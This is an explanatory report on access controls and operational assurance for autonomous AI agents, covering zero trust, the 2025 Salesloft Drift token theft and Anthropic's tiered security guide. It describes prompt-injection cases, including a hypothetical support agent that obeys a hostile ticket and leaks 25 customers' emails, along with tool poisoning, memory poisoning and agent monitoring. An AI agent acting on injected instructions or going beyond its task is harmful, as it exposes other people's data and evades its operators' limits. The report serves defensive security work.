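# Provisioning-time controls and operational assurance for autonomous software agents

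## Granting access and showing that the limits hold

An autonomous software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps with tools, with little or no human approval of each step. It might answer customers' complaints, repair code or copy records from one system to another. Someone first has to give it access, such as an account, a set of permissions or a digital key. Administrators call this provisioning, and the limits they set while doing it are provisioning-time controls. Once the agent is running, someone also has to show that the limits are in force and that the agent's actions stay within its task. "Operational assurance" is a descriptive phrase, with no standard definition, for the evidence that shows this.

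An organisation may choose an agent's limits carefully but keep no record of whether they held, or it may keep exhaustive records of an agent whose permissions nobody deliberately chose. For any deployment, it therefore helps to ask what the organisation fixed when it granted access, what evidence existed while the agent ran, and what someone outside the organisation could check.

### What an administrator sets up

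An agent's model produces text. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, turns some of that text into actions. If the output names a tool, such as a function that looks up a customer, the harness calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. Most tools work by sending a request to another system's application programming interface (API), and that system needs proof of who is making it. The harness supplies a credential, usually a token, which lets its holder use a service within stated limits until it expires or someone revokes it.

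Provisioning starts when an administrator registers the agent with an identity provider, the service that verifies accounts across an organisation's systems. Letting the agent work under an employee's account is quicker but makes the records ambiguous. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage, points out in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that a log of the employee's account cannot show whether the employee acted, the agent acted on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

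Next come permissions. The administrator can pick them one by one or assign a role, a ready-made bundle that somebody wrote for a whole job. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving only the access a task needs. (A stricter version, least agency, also limits what each tool may do, how often and where.)

The agent then needs a token. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), an engineering blog post from a company that sells software for this purpose, describes how agents often get one. The agent presents a fixed ID and secret to the identity provider and receives a token that doesn't identify the user the agent is working for. Downstream services sometimes share a single token with broad access. Many systems accept any valid token, whatever its original purpose, and check expiry inconsistently. Red Hat doesn't say how many deployments work this way,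 so it is hard to tell how typical they are. It recommends exchanging the token for a narrower, short-lived one at each onward call, and checking expiry and revocation every time.

Last, the administrator decides where the agent's process runs and what it can reach. A sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine, keeps the process away from other files and programs on the same computer, and network rules restrict the addresses it can contact. These limits help even when the agent's permissions are too broad, since a token for the payroll system is of little use to a process that cannot connect to that system. However, they cannot block the files, tools and connections that the agent needs for its work.

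### One request under zero trust

Much of the thinking about enforcing such limits rests on zero trust, a security approach that checks each request against policy instead of granting access because of network location. In older corporate networks, a firewall guarded the edge, and anyone who had logged in behind it, or an intruder who got past it, could reach a broad range of systems. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out the alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and start by assuming that an attacker is already inside the network.

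An organisation that follows the seven tenets of zero trust treats every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. It secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network, and grants access to one resource for one session at a time, with the least privileges the task needs. Its access policy takes account of changing facts such as the state of the device, the time of day and the requester's past behaviour. The organisation monitors the condition of its machines. It authenticates and authorises each requester before granting access, keeps re-evaluating afterwards, and uses the data it collects to improve its policies.

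The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee whose company laptop needs to connect to a human-resources database. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point. There, a policy engine checks it against the access rules and the available information about the employee, the laptop and current threats, then logs its decision. If the engine approves the request, another part of the decision point sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by supplying a session key. The laptop and gateway, which together make up the enforcement point, then connect and exchange encrypted data. The decision point closes the channel when the work ends or when a security event occurs, such as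 a time-out or a failure to re-authenticate.

"Zero Trust Architecture" is unclear about how often access is checked. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions per request, but its third tenet grants access per session and allows that the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person consulting a database, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in a session. The enforcement point also cannot apply further policy to traffic that has passed it. Rose and colleagues compare the space beyond it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has cleared security counts as trusted.

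Software agents fall within the model's scope, since a "subject", its term for whoever makes a request, can be a person, an application or another non-human entity. But the model works best for subjects with a settled role and regular habits. An organisation is supposed to base its access rules on defined roles and needs, and the better kind of policy engine compares each request with the subject's recent history. If an HR employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, a jump past 100 may trigger an alert. Rose and colleagues warn that a simpler engine, which judges every request on its own, can miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. They mostly consider thieves with stolen credentials and malicious insiders, and they accept that either may still reach whatever the account's permissions cover.

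AI agents appear in one short passage, about software that administers security in place of a human. How such software should authenticate itself was "an open issue" in 2020. The passage also raises the possibility that an attacker could trick the software into doing something the attacker has no right to do. This risk has since proved real, and it extends well beyond security administration.

### Permitted, authorised, taken

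Three sets make the difficulty easier to state. Let G(t) be the actions that an agent's access permits at time t, T the actions that its task authorises, and A the actions it takes. An action here is one call with all its particulars, so reading one customer's record and reading another's are two different actions. For an agent that answers support tickets, the possibilities look like this:

| Action | In G(t)? | In T? | What happens |
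|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer whose ticket is open | Yes | Yes | Ordinary work |
| Read an unrelated customer's record | Yes | No | The call succeeds, outside the task |
| Open the payroll system | No | No | The enforcement point blocks the call |
| Reply in a queue that the administrator forgot to include | No | Yes | The agent gets stuck |

Provisioning fixes G at the start, as G(0). Least privilege is then the advice to bring G(0) as close to T as possible. For the rest of the run, assurance has to show two things:

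G(t) ⊆ G(0), and A ⊆ T.

The limits hold if the agent's access has not grown and everything it did belonged to its task. Access can grow when an administrator widens a role for another purpose, a service adds a function to an existing permission, or the agent finds a forgotten password in a file. Access can also last too long, as when a token remains valid after the job it was issued for has ended.

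In practice, G(t) and T rarely match. If they were identical, a working enforcement point would settle both questions, because the agent could do nothing outside its task. But permissions cover kinds of action ("read customer records"), whereas the task depends on the case at hand (read the record of the customer who wrote this ticket). Some actions are therefore in G(t) but outside T, and a check of identity and permissions will allow all of them.

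An agent can enter that region by simply misreading its instructions. An attacker can also push it there by prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Language models have no built-in way to tell a trusted instruction from a hostile one in the data. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result on shared supercomputers and calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". Such sites typically organise files by user, so a researcher who belongs to three projects and asks an agent to process data for one of them gives it access to all three datasets. An attacker hides an instruction in the header of an image file, the agent reads it, and data from the other projects leaves over the encrypted connection to the AI model, which the site has to keep open for the agent to work. The login and file permissions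 were valid. The paper concludes that zero trust as organisations now deploy it, which focuses on who is asking and in what context, is necessary but not sufficient for agents.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, come close to the idea of G(t) through delegation, in which a person or an agent passes some authority to another agent. They write D for the most authority an agent has legitimately received and E(t) for what it may exercise at time t, and they require that E(t) ⊆ D. This is useful because E(t) can shrink while every credential stays valid. Suppose one agent hands a subtask to a second, and someone then discovers that an attacker controls the first. The second agent's token still works, but policy can restrict what the agent may do until the matter is clear. Khan and Syed argue for this with a decision procedure and worked examples, and they leave detecting the compromise to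 other systems. A rule of this kind governs G but does not determine whether the agent did what the user asked.

### A support agent with 40 permissions

A hypothetical software company puts an agent on its support desk. The administrator assigns the agent the ticketing service's standard support role, which allows 40 API actions. The task needs only 6 of them: listing the queue, opening a ticket, looking up the customer who wrote it, searching the help articles, posting a reply and closing the ticket. The other 34 include issuing refunds, deleting tickets and exporting the whole customer list.

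On an ordinary day, the agent handles 500 tickets with 3,000 calls, 500 of which are customer look-ups. One day, ticket 311 contains an instruction to look up 25 other customers and paste their email addresses into the reply, and the agent does so. It makes 3,025 calls that day, 26 of which (the 25 extra look-ups and the reply) lie outside T.

A permissions review compares the role with the task. The reviewer finds that the task does not need 34 of the role's 40 actions. Removing them reduces the blast radius, which is the harm the agent could do if it were mistaken or compromised. A hostile ticket could then no longer trigger a refund or a bulk export. Removing them would not have helped with ticket 311, because all 26 stray calls used the six actions the task needs. The review also describes the role only at the time of the review. If the ticketing service adds two actions to the role that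 afternoon, the agent holds 42, and the reviewer will not find out until the next review.

The request log for the whole day shows 3,025 calls, all with valid tokens and all allowed. None used the 34 spare actions. Look-ups rose 5 per cent, from 500 to 525, which would not trigger an alarm on the scale of NIST's human-resources example, where the count has to more than triple. If the log also records which ticket the agent was handling at each call, a rule of one look-up per ticket immediately identifies ticket 311. However, the log may still omit the paragraph that caused the calls. It also does not record permissions that the agent acquired but did not use, or anything the agent did with a different credential.

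A check of outcomes looks at the finished work. A supervisor who reads the reply to ticket 311 will see immediately what happened, but if she reads a random 50 of the 500 closed tickets, she has a one in ten chance of reading that one. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 28 of the 500 tickets were bad, a sample of 50 would miss them all about one time in twenty. And if the agent had looked up the 25 customers without mentioning them in its reply, the outcome would have been normal even though the agent had gone outside its task.

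None of the three checks records T. The review lists G at one moment, the log lists A (or the part of it that passed through one service), and the supervisor keeps T in her head. A can be compared with T automatically only if T is written down. Li and colleagues try this with a profile for each agent, which states the files it may touch, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may call and the amount of data it may move. A user can write the profile by hand or start from a template, or a language model can infer it from the task description, in which case the agent is checked against another model output. In a controlled test using the developers' own suite of attacks, the profile checks alone caught 75 per cent. Reaching 100 per cent took an additional list of known injection patterns, which attackers can evade by varying their injections. The results are weak evidence of how the system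 would perform elsewhere, but they do suggest that a written T will be an approximation.

### What auditors test

Financial auditors similarly distinguish between how a control is designed and how it works in practice. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, calls for tests of both. To test design effectiveness, auditors check whether the control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, they check whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. The standard ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest as asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself, and auditors may not infer that a control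 works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

Both rules apply to the support desk. Once the company has trimmed the role's permissions, performing the control again would mean sending the 34 forbidden calls with the same kind of token the agent uses, preferably in a test copy of the system, and counting the refusals. A month without complaints would not replace this test.

SOC 2 reports on cloud services make the same distinction. In these reports, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Customers commonly ask for one before they buy, according to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a specified date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters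 Kluwer, 2022). *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement hosted on the US Department of Labor's website, lists the contents of a Type 2 report as management's description of the system, management's assertion that the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results. The auditor checks a sample of days across the period rather than every day, according to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a page by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice.

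The difference between the two types matters for access limits. Rose and colleagues suggest that an organisation may want to run a new zero-trust policy in a reporting-only mode at first, letting most requests through while administrators compare the logs with the policy. During that period, the limit can be well designed on paper but not yet block much.

The parallel with auditing holds up well for G(t). A gateway that blocks 34 actions is ordinary software, so an auditor can test it on sampled days and read the log of policy changes that Rose and colleagues say an organisation must keep. An auditor who does both has decent grounds to conclude that the agent's access did not grow.

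The problem is with A. Sampling works when the days an auditor skips resemble the days she tests, but an agent can make different choices from one day to the next under the same controls. Older workflow software follows steps set in advance, while an agent can revise its plan based on what it reads. Li and colleagues draw this contrast but do not measure how much runs differ. Attackers also do not choose their tickets at random.

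Under AS 2201, an auditor may conclude that a fully automated control still works without repeating the test if the control has not changed since it was last tested and the company's general controls over its programs and access are still effective. The standard allows this because such controls do not generally break down through human failure. It also includes a caveat that a control may depend on the data it uses, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. An agent depends in the same way on every ticket, file and web page it reads, many of them written by strangers. Even if the company leaves the model, the harness and the permissions unchanged for a year, a new ticket may lead to an action that nobody has seen before. A Type 2 report could truthfully record that every access control on the support agent operated throughout the year, including the day of ticket 311.

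### Who would want the evidence

The deploying organisation is in principle best placed to compare G, T and A, because it wrote the policy, runs the harness and knows the task. But it also has the most to lose from a bad answer, and it usually controls the logs. Outsiders therefore have to take its word unless it can offer evidence they can verify themselves. Attestation is one example. It is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of which software is running on a machine.

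If the model runs on its provider's servers, the text of ticket 311 and the model's output requesting 25 look-ups both passed through them. That text could be the best evidence of why the agent left its task, but the provider cannot tell from it alone what the token permitted or whether the harness carried out the calls.

An auditor sees only what the organisation supplies and what her own tests find. Her report may also have a limited readership. SOC 2 reports are for readers who know enough about the system to interpret them. The appendix comparing SOC reports includes current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators in this group, but not the general public. A regulator may have the power to demand more than the report, but it can only obtain records that somebody kept, and it will often ask for them months after the event.

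The service on which the agent acts, here the ticketing company, keeps its own record of every call, independent of the deploying organisation. It can also refuse a call or revoke a token immediately. However, it does not know what task the agent was given. If a request carries a valid token and asks for something the token permits, the service cannot tell from the request alone whether the sender is the agent doing its task, the agent following someone else's instructions, or a thief who has copied the token.

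## The Salesloft Drift token theft of 2025

In August 2025, a criminal group used stolen tokens to copy customer records from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find sales leads. Many Salesloft customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their sales contacts and support cases. Salesforce accepted the group's requests because they carried valid Drift tokens.

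### From March to September

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for notices, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. A Google analyst explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

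According to Google's public report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), the group stole data from Salesforce instances between 8 August and at least 18 August. It exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August, it also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

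Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), first posted on 26 August, attributed the problem to the app's connection and denied any vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce disabled the connection on 28 August. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Austin Larsen, who co-wrote Google's report, told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", a figure that is not in the report. Google kept to that estimate later in the week, after finding that the theft extended beyond Salesforce. Salesforce referred only to "a small number of customers". Larsen's wording could include companies that had a Drift connection but lost nothing, so 700 is an estimate of how many organisations were exposed. The number that lost data may be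 lower, although 700 is often repeated as that number.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), dated 12 September, confirms the token theft and the revocation date but does not give the number of victims. The FBI released the notice under its own name and noted that it had coordinated the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Larry Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security vendor Netskope, incorrectly calls it a joint advisory with CISA in an article for the trade publication MeriTalk. He also writes that nobody had to breach Drift itself, which contradicts Salesloft's account of the break-in.

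### What an OAuth token proves

The OAuth standard lets one application act on a user's account in another without knowing the user's password. To connect Drift, an employee with sufficient privileges logged in to Salesforce and approved the access Drift requested. Salesforce then issued an access token, which Drift attached to its requests, and a refresh token, which Drift could exchange for a new access token when the old one expired. Nobody had to log in again, so the chat agent could work at any hour.

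Tokens of this kind are usually bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Salesforce can check that the token is genuine and still valid, and look up what it permits. These checks show that somebody once approved Drift's access, but not that Drift is sending the request.

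The employee's password and second login factor were needed only to approve access, so a thief with a copy of the token can use that access without them. The FBI describes the same weakness in a related fraud, in which callers persuaded employees to approve a malicious app. Multi-factor authentication, password resets and login monitoring often failed to stop that app, and its activity could look trustworthy because Salesforce had issued the tokens.

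An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to the application that requested it. The application signs its requests with a private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. The identity company Okta, which sells products with this feature, recommends it in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) as a defence against stolen tokens. It works as long as the thief doesn't also have the key. The Drift attackers had entered the environment that held the tokens, so DPoP would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys where the attackers couldn't use or copy them.

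### Five days at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timestamped record of what the thieves did in its Salesforce account, where it kept customer support cases. Cloudflare had used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the thieves did with the stolen credential |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record in the account |
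| 13th, 19:33 | Examined the structure of the support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and looked up the limits on API use |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Logged in from a new address, exported the text of the cases, and deleted the export job |

The export took just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. It also searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support cases. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare first heard of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export.

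The credential permitted all of these requests, but none served the task for which Cloudflare had installed Drift (in the earlier terms, they were in G but outside T). Excessive permissions, a lack of later review and a failure to notice abnormal use each contributed to the thefts from Drift's customers, though not equally at every company.

### Permissions wider than the work

A chat agent that passes on enquiries may need to look up a contact or open a support case, but it seems unlikely to need to read the text of a company's existing cases in bulk. Cloudflare doesn't explain what permissions it gave Drift or why, and neither Google nor Salesloft lists what customers typically granted. The evidence that Drift's access was too broad is therefore indirect, and consists mainly of what the thieves managed to do with that access.

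Users can easily grant an application broad access by accident. Vanta, a compliance-software company, explains that its Salesforce connection requests a permission called "api". This permission gives an application API access to the account of whoever approves the request. If an administrator approves it, the application may get an administrator's access.

Administrators can instead create a separate Salesforce user for each application. The software company Pylon recommends this for its own product in *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?*. Its core integration needs permission to create, read and edit accounts and contacts, and to read user and organisation records, but not to modify all data. If Cloudflare had set up a similar user for Drift, with no access to existing cases, the export on 17 August would have failed, although the thieves could still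 have copied any contacts Drift could read. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so the thieves had no such connection to exploit.

Each customer's Salesforce administrator could have seen the evidence of this failure on any day by inspecting Drift's permissions, without waiting for suspicious activity. But a list of permissions doesn't show how sensitive the records are. An administrator who saw that Drift could read support cases would not have learned that the cases contained 104 API tokens.

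### Access that nobody reviewed

Some companies may have lost data through a tool they had stopped using. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found one victim that may have been a former Drift customer, though it was still confirming this in late August. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that SpyCloud was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift but still had data exposed. By contrast, Secureworks, a Sophos company, had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

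An expiry date on the original approval would have limited this kind of exposure, as would a rule requiring the administrator to revoke an application's tokens when the contract ends. The customer could see the evidence in its own list of connected applications. Salesloft also knew which customers had left and could have deleted any tokens it still held for them.

A review would have helped less at companies still using Drift. A reviewer at Cloudflare in July would have found an approved application doing a job the company wanted done. The reviewer might have narrowed its permissions but would have had no reason to disconnect it. Google also recommends shorter session limits, which reduce how long a stolen access token works, but a thief who also has the refresh token may be able to get another.

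Kovalsky uses the phrase "authority drift" for the growth of an agent's access beyond what somebody originally approved, until nobody can account for all of it. He gives three ways it happens:

- **Inheritance:** the agent picks up the access of a system it connects to.
- **Integration:** a developer connects the agent to another tool to solve an immediate problem.
- **Convenience:** someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up, and nobody revisits it once the agent works.

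The phrase is a useful description, although a Netskope employee coined it and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. For example, if a Salesforce application depends on the permissions of the employee who approved it, a promotion that expands the employee's access can also expand the application's, even though nobody has changed the application's settings.

The Drift case is weaker evidence of authority drift than Kovalsky suggests. None of the published accounts shows that a customer's grant to Drift grew after approval. The grant may have been too wide from the start, which is a provisioning mistake, or it may have outlasted the need for it. An organisation that only watched for growth would have missed either problem.

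### Use that did not look like Drift

Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of IP addresses. The thieves connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. One of their programs connected under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

A customer connecting Drift could have allowed access only from the known addresses, as Okta had done for its Salesforce account. The attackers tried a stolen Drift token on that account and failed because the connection came from an unauthorised address. Okta found the attempts when it checked its logs after learning of the compromise. These details come from Okta itself, in a post that also promotes its products, but its explanation fits Salesloft's description of normal traffic, and both the FBI and Cloudflare recommend address restrictions.

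The restriction took considerable work because Okta had to route its employees' connections through a private network with fixed addresses. Okta also notes that many cloud services don't offer such restrictions. The restriction would have been less useful if the attackers had sent their requests through Drift's own servers.

Without such a restriction, a customer had to notice the activity in time. Cloudflare had about four and a half days between the first login and the export. An alert for logins from unfamiliar addresses could have given it that time to react, whereas an alert for large exports would have left about three minutes.

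Most of the evidence was in Salesforce's records, and customers could not necessarily see all of it. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 told customers to examine their login histories, audit trails and API logs, and the more detailed Event Monitoring logs "if enabled". Google advised them to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the attacker's exact queries. Salesforce was also in the best position to notice one address using the tokens of many different companies. Its security team detected unusual activity, but its advisory doesn't include the date. The tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known theft.

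Drift's traffic logs would not have recorded the thieves' requests, which went straight to Salesforce. But Salesloft had other evidence in its GitHub account, where the attackers had been active since March. Noticing them there could have prevented the thefts.

### What outsiders could check

Customers initially had to rely on Salesloft, which wrongly told them that the incident had affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported the theft of email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

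The addresses and program names that Google and Salesloft published were more useful, because any Salesloft customer could compare them with its own Salesforce logs, as Okta did, without having to trust Salesloft's conclusion about who was affected. Cloudflare's customers had no access to Cloudflare's Salesforce logs. Cloudflare formally notified those affected on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

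Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate, and the investigation ended on 30 September. Earlier that month, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub or AWS, or why it stored the tokens where it did. In its later public summary, Salesloft said that the attackers had used its GitHub access tokens but did not explain how they got them. Mandiant verified that the Drift and Salesloft systems were separate, but the summary contains only Salesloft's description of that work, so readers cannot examine the evidence.

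### The agent's part in the theft

The thieves used their own software to send requests to Salesforce, so the attack did not depend on a bad decision by Drift's AI model. None of the accounts from Google, Salesloft or Cloudflare describes anyone manipulating the chat agent. The same method works against other connected applications. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, another business application, as Okta reports in *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

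The case therefore shows how companies handle an agent's credentials, but not how good the agent's judgment is. Okta's address restriction would not have stopped a prompt injection like the one in ticket 311, because the resulting requests would have come from Drift's usual servers.

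## Anthropic's tiered guide and the Agentic Trust Framework

Companies that deploy agents need different defences against stolen credentials and misled agents. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a guide for these companies. The blog post introducing it, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), gives two reasons for concern. First, AI has cut the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from months to hours, which endangers the systems that agents run on. Second, traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

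The full guide has 34 pages, but the PDF that Anthropic distributes freely is an 8-page excerpt, according to reading notes on jc-aiwiki. The excerpt ends before the detailed controls. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and Sprinto's *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents*, which draw on more of the guide, are the main public sources for those controls. Both companies sell products in this field and have a reason to promote the guide, but their descriptions of the controls largely agree.

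### Threats, principles and tiers

Anthropic starts from the same zero-trust principles as NIST, then lists the main threats to agents. Prompt injection comes first, followed by tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool or its description. Black & White Path's *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook* gives the example of a malicious server that poses as an email service and copies every message the agent sends.

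Identity and privilege abuse includes the "confused deputy" problem, where an attacker controls an agent with few permissions and uses it to pass a plausible request to an agent with many. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, so one successful attack can affect later work. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component before the company installs it.

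The controls against these threats come in three tiers, each building on the one below. Anthropic's blog post calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, as does Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents*. The guide itself uses Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, which is confirmed by a sentence Pomerium quotes from it: "Expect the Advanced tier to become Enterprise standard as the space evolves". This could mislead a buyer, because "Advanced" is the middle tier in the blog post and the top tier in the guide.

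The Foundation tier alone is enough only for small teams. Most organisations should aim for Enterprise, while Advanced is for regulated industries, national security and other settings where a breach would have severe consequences. Anthropic expects each tier's requirements to move down a tier over time, so a company that doesn't add controls will eventually stop meeting the requirements of its current tier.

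### Three domains, tier by tier

Identity comes first because permissions and logs both depend on knowing which agent is acting. At the Foundation tier, every agent has a cryptographic identity, which it proves by showing that it holds a secret key. A plain label such as "support-agent-7" would not be enough, because any program could claim it. Short-lived tokens, which Sprinto says last minutes, replace permanent API keys and shared passwords.

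At the Enterprise tier, each agent has an X.509 certificate, a signed file that ties its name to its key. The organisation issues, renews and revokes these certificates. The agent and the service it contacts check each other's certificates before they exchange data, a procedure called mutual TLS. At the Advanced tier, dedicated hardware holds the agent's secret key and signs for the agent without releasing the key. Attestation adds evidence about the software on the machine.

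Each step gives better evidence of which agent sent a request, but not of whether the request was part of the agent's task. A support agent with a hardware key would have signed all 26 stray calls for ticket 311.

At the Foundation tier, the system grants permissions by role and denies anything a role doesn't expressly allow. The Enterprise tier adds rules based on attributes such as the time, the agent's location, the sensitivity of the data and a risk score. An agent can also receive extra access for a task and lose it afterwards. At the Advanced tier, the system rechecks permissions at every action instead of once per session, and extra access expires as soon as the work is done.

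On the hypothetical support desk, a Foundation role would include the 6 actions the agent needs and exclude the other 34. An Enterprise rule could block look-ups at three in the morning or access to customer records the company has marked as sensitive. An Advanced system would decide whether to allow each of the day's 3,025 calls. If it checked only whether the agent may look up customers, it would allow the 25 extra look-ups. To refuse them, it would also have to check which ticket is open and who wrote it.

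Anthropic divides observability into auditing, which covers what happened on the systems an agent touched, and traceability, which covers the agent's tool calls, reasoning steps and creation of other agents. At the Foundation tier, logs record the agent's identity, the operation and the context, with an ID for each request. At the Enterprise tier, cryptographic checks reveal changes to the log, and distributed tracing attaches the same ID to all work that follows from a request, even across several agents. At the Advanced tier, records stream to a central security system and are complete enough for an investigator to replay the agent's work.

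On the support desk, a full trace would include the text of ticket 311, which the request log might omit. Replaying the trace means stepping through what the model read and wrote at the time, because running the model again could produce a different answer. The recorded reasoning is also the model's own text, so it can suggest but not prove why the agent acted.

### What the controls leave behind

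SuanNi, in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, counts six domains in the guide, Pomerium and Sprinto count seven, and Dhanave counts eight. The table below uses Pomerium's seven, but the sorting into columns is an interpretation. The last column lists what an outsider could check if the organisation kept the material and granted access to it.

| Domain | Set at provisioning | Acts during operation | Evidence an outsider could check |
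|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authentication | Cryptographic ID, certificate, hardware-held key | Token expiry, mutual TLS | Certificate records, hardware attestation |
| Access and privilege | Roles, denial by default, attribute rules | Temporary access, a decision at every action | Policy history, refusals that a tester can reproduce |
| Isolation | List of permitted callers, sandbox settings, confidential computing | Services reject other callers, the sandbox blocks access | Repeated connection tests, attestation of protected hardware |
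| Observability and tracing | Choice of events to record, request IDs | Tracing across agents, streaming to a security system | Logs with integrity checks, replayable records |
| Monitoring and response | Alert thresholds, response playbooks | Learned baselines, automatic containment | Alert histories, results of planted test attacks |
| Input and output controls | Data formats, known attack patterns, approval rules | Filters, classifiers, human approval | Approval records, filter tests with hostile inputs |
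| Integrity and governance | Versioned and signed configurations, written policies | Automated checks that reject unsigned changes | Signatures, version history |

Much of the last column depends on the upper tiers. Integrity checks on logs and signed configurations start at the Enterprise tier, and attestation starts at Advanced. A company could meet every Foundation requirement and still have only ordinary logs, which its administrators may be able to edit. An outside tester could confirm that forbidden calls fail today, but would have to trust the company's account of whether they failed last month.

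Anthropic treats network boundaries as only a backstop for isolation. The main control is for each service to accept only the callers its policy names. Where this is enforced matters because a service run by someone else can then produce a record of refusals that the deploying company can't alter.

None of these controls covers an agent that the security team doesn't know about. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing employees' requests for agents leads to unofficial use that the company can't observe at all.

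### From planning to incident response

Black & White Path and SuanNi, whose articles are condensed republications, list the same eight phases for putting the controls in place:

1. Agree on requirements with the security, legal, compliance and business teams.
2. Manage supply-chain risk, starting with an inventory of models and other components.
3. Define what the agent may and may not do, when it must refer a decision to someone else, and how large its blast radius is.
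4. Defend against prompt injection by marking and isolating untrusted text.
5. Restrict tools to an approved list and check the parameters of each call.
6. Protect credentials.
7. Keep the memories of different sessions apart and check them for tampering.
8. Measure the results.

The third phase comes closest to writing down T. But a list of permitted operations has the same weakness as a role, since it wouldn't specify which customers the support agent may look up.

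The guide's last part, on security operations, uses the term "Agentic SOAR". SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) is software that carries out prepared steps when an alert arrives. The agentic version uses AI agents to investigate cases that nobody prepared for. An agent with read-only access gathers evidence on each alert, and human analysts take the alerts that need judgment. Black & White Path adds that Anthropic advises companies to rehearse five simultaneous incidents instead of one severe one, and to protect the response system as a valuable target.

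Anthropic wants companies to "automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions", according to Pomerium. AI models can take notes and draft the final report, but people should decide on containment, disclosure and messages to customers. This seems to conflict with the Enterprise tier, which includes automatic containment. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner, describes such containment as ending an agent's session and revoking its credentials. A company could reconcile the two by letting software stop a single agent while a person decides whether to shut down a whole service. It should settle this before an incident, because stopping one agent halfway through a payment run may also be a serious decision.

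Anthropic also recommends automatic updates wherever an organization can tolerate an outage from a bad one, because it considers waiting for manual approval riskier now than the occasional faulty update. The system installs signed updates from a trusted supplier without manual approval and rejects unsigned changes. The signature shows who released the update, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the supplier's release process.

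### Least agency

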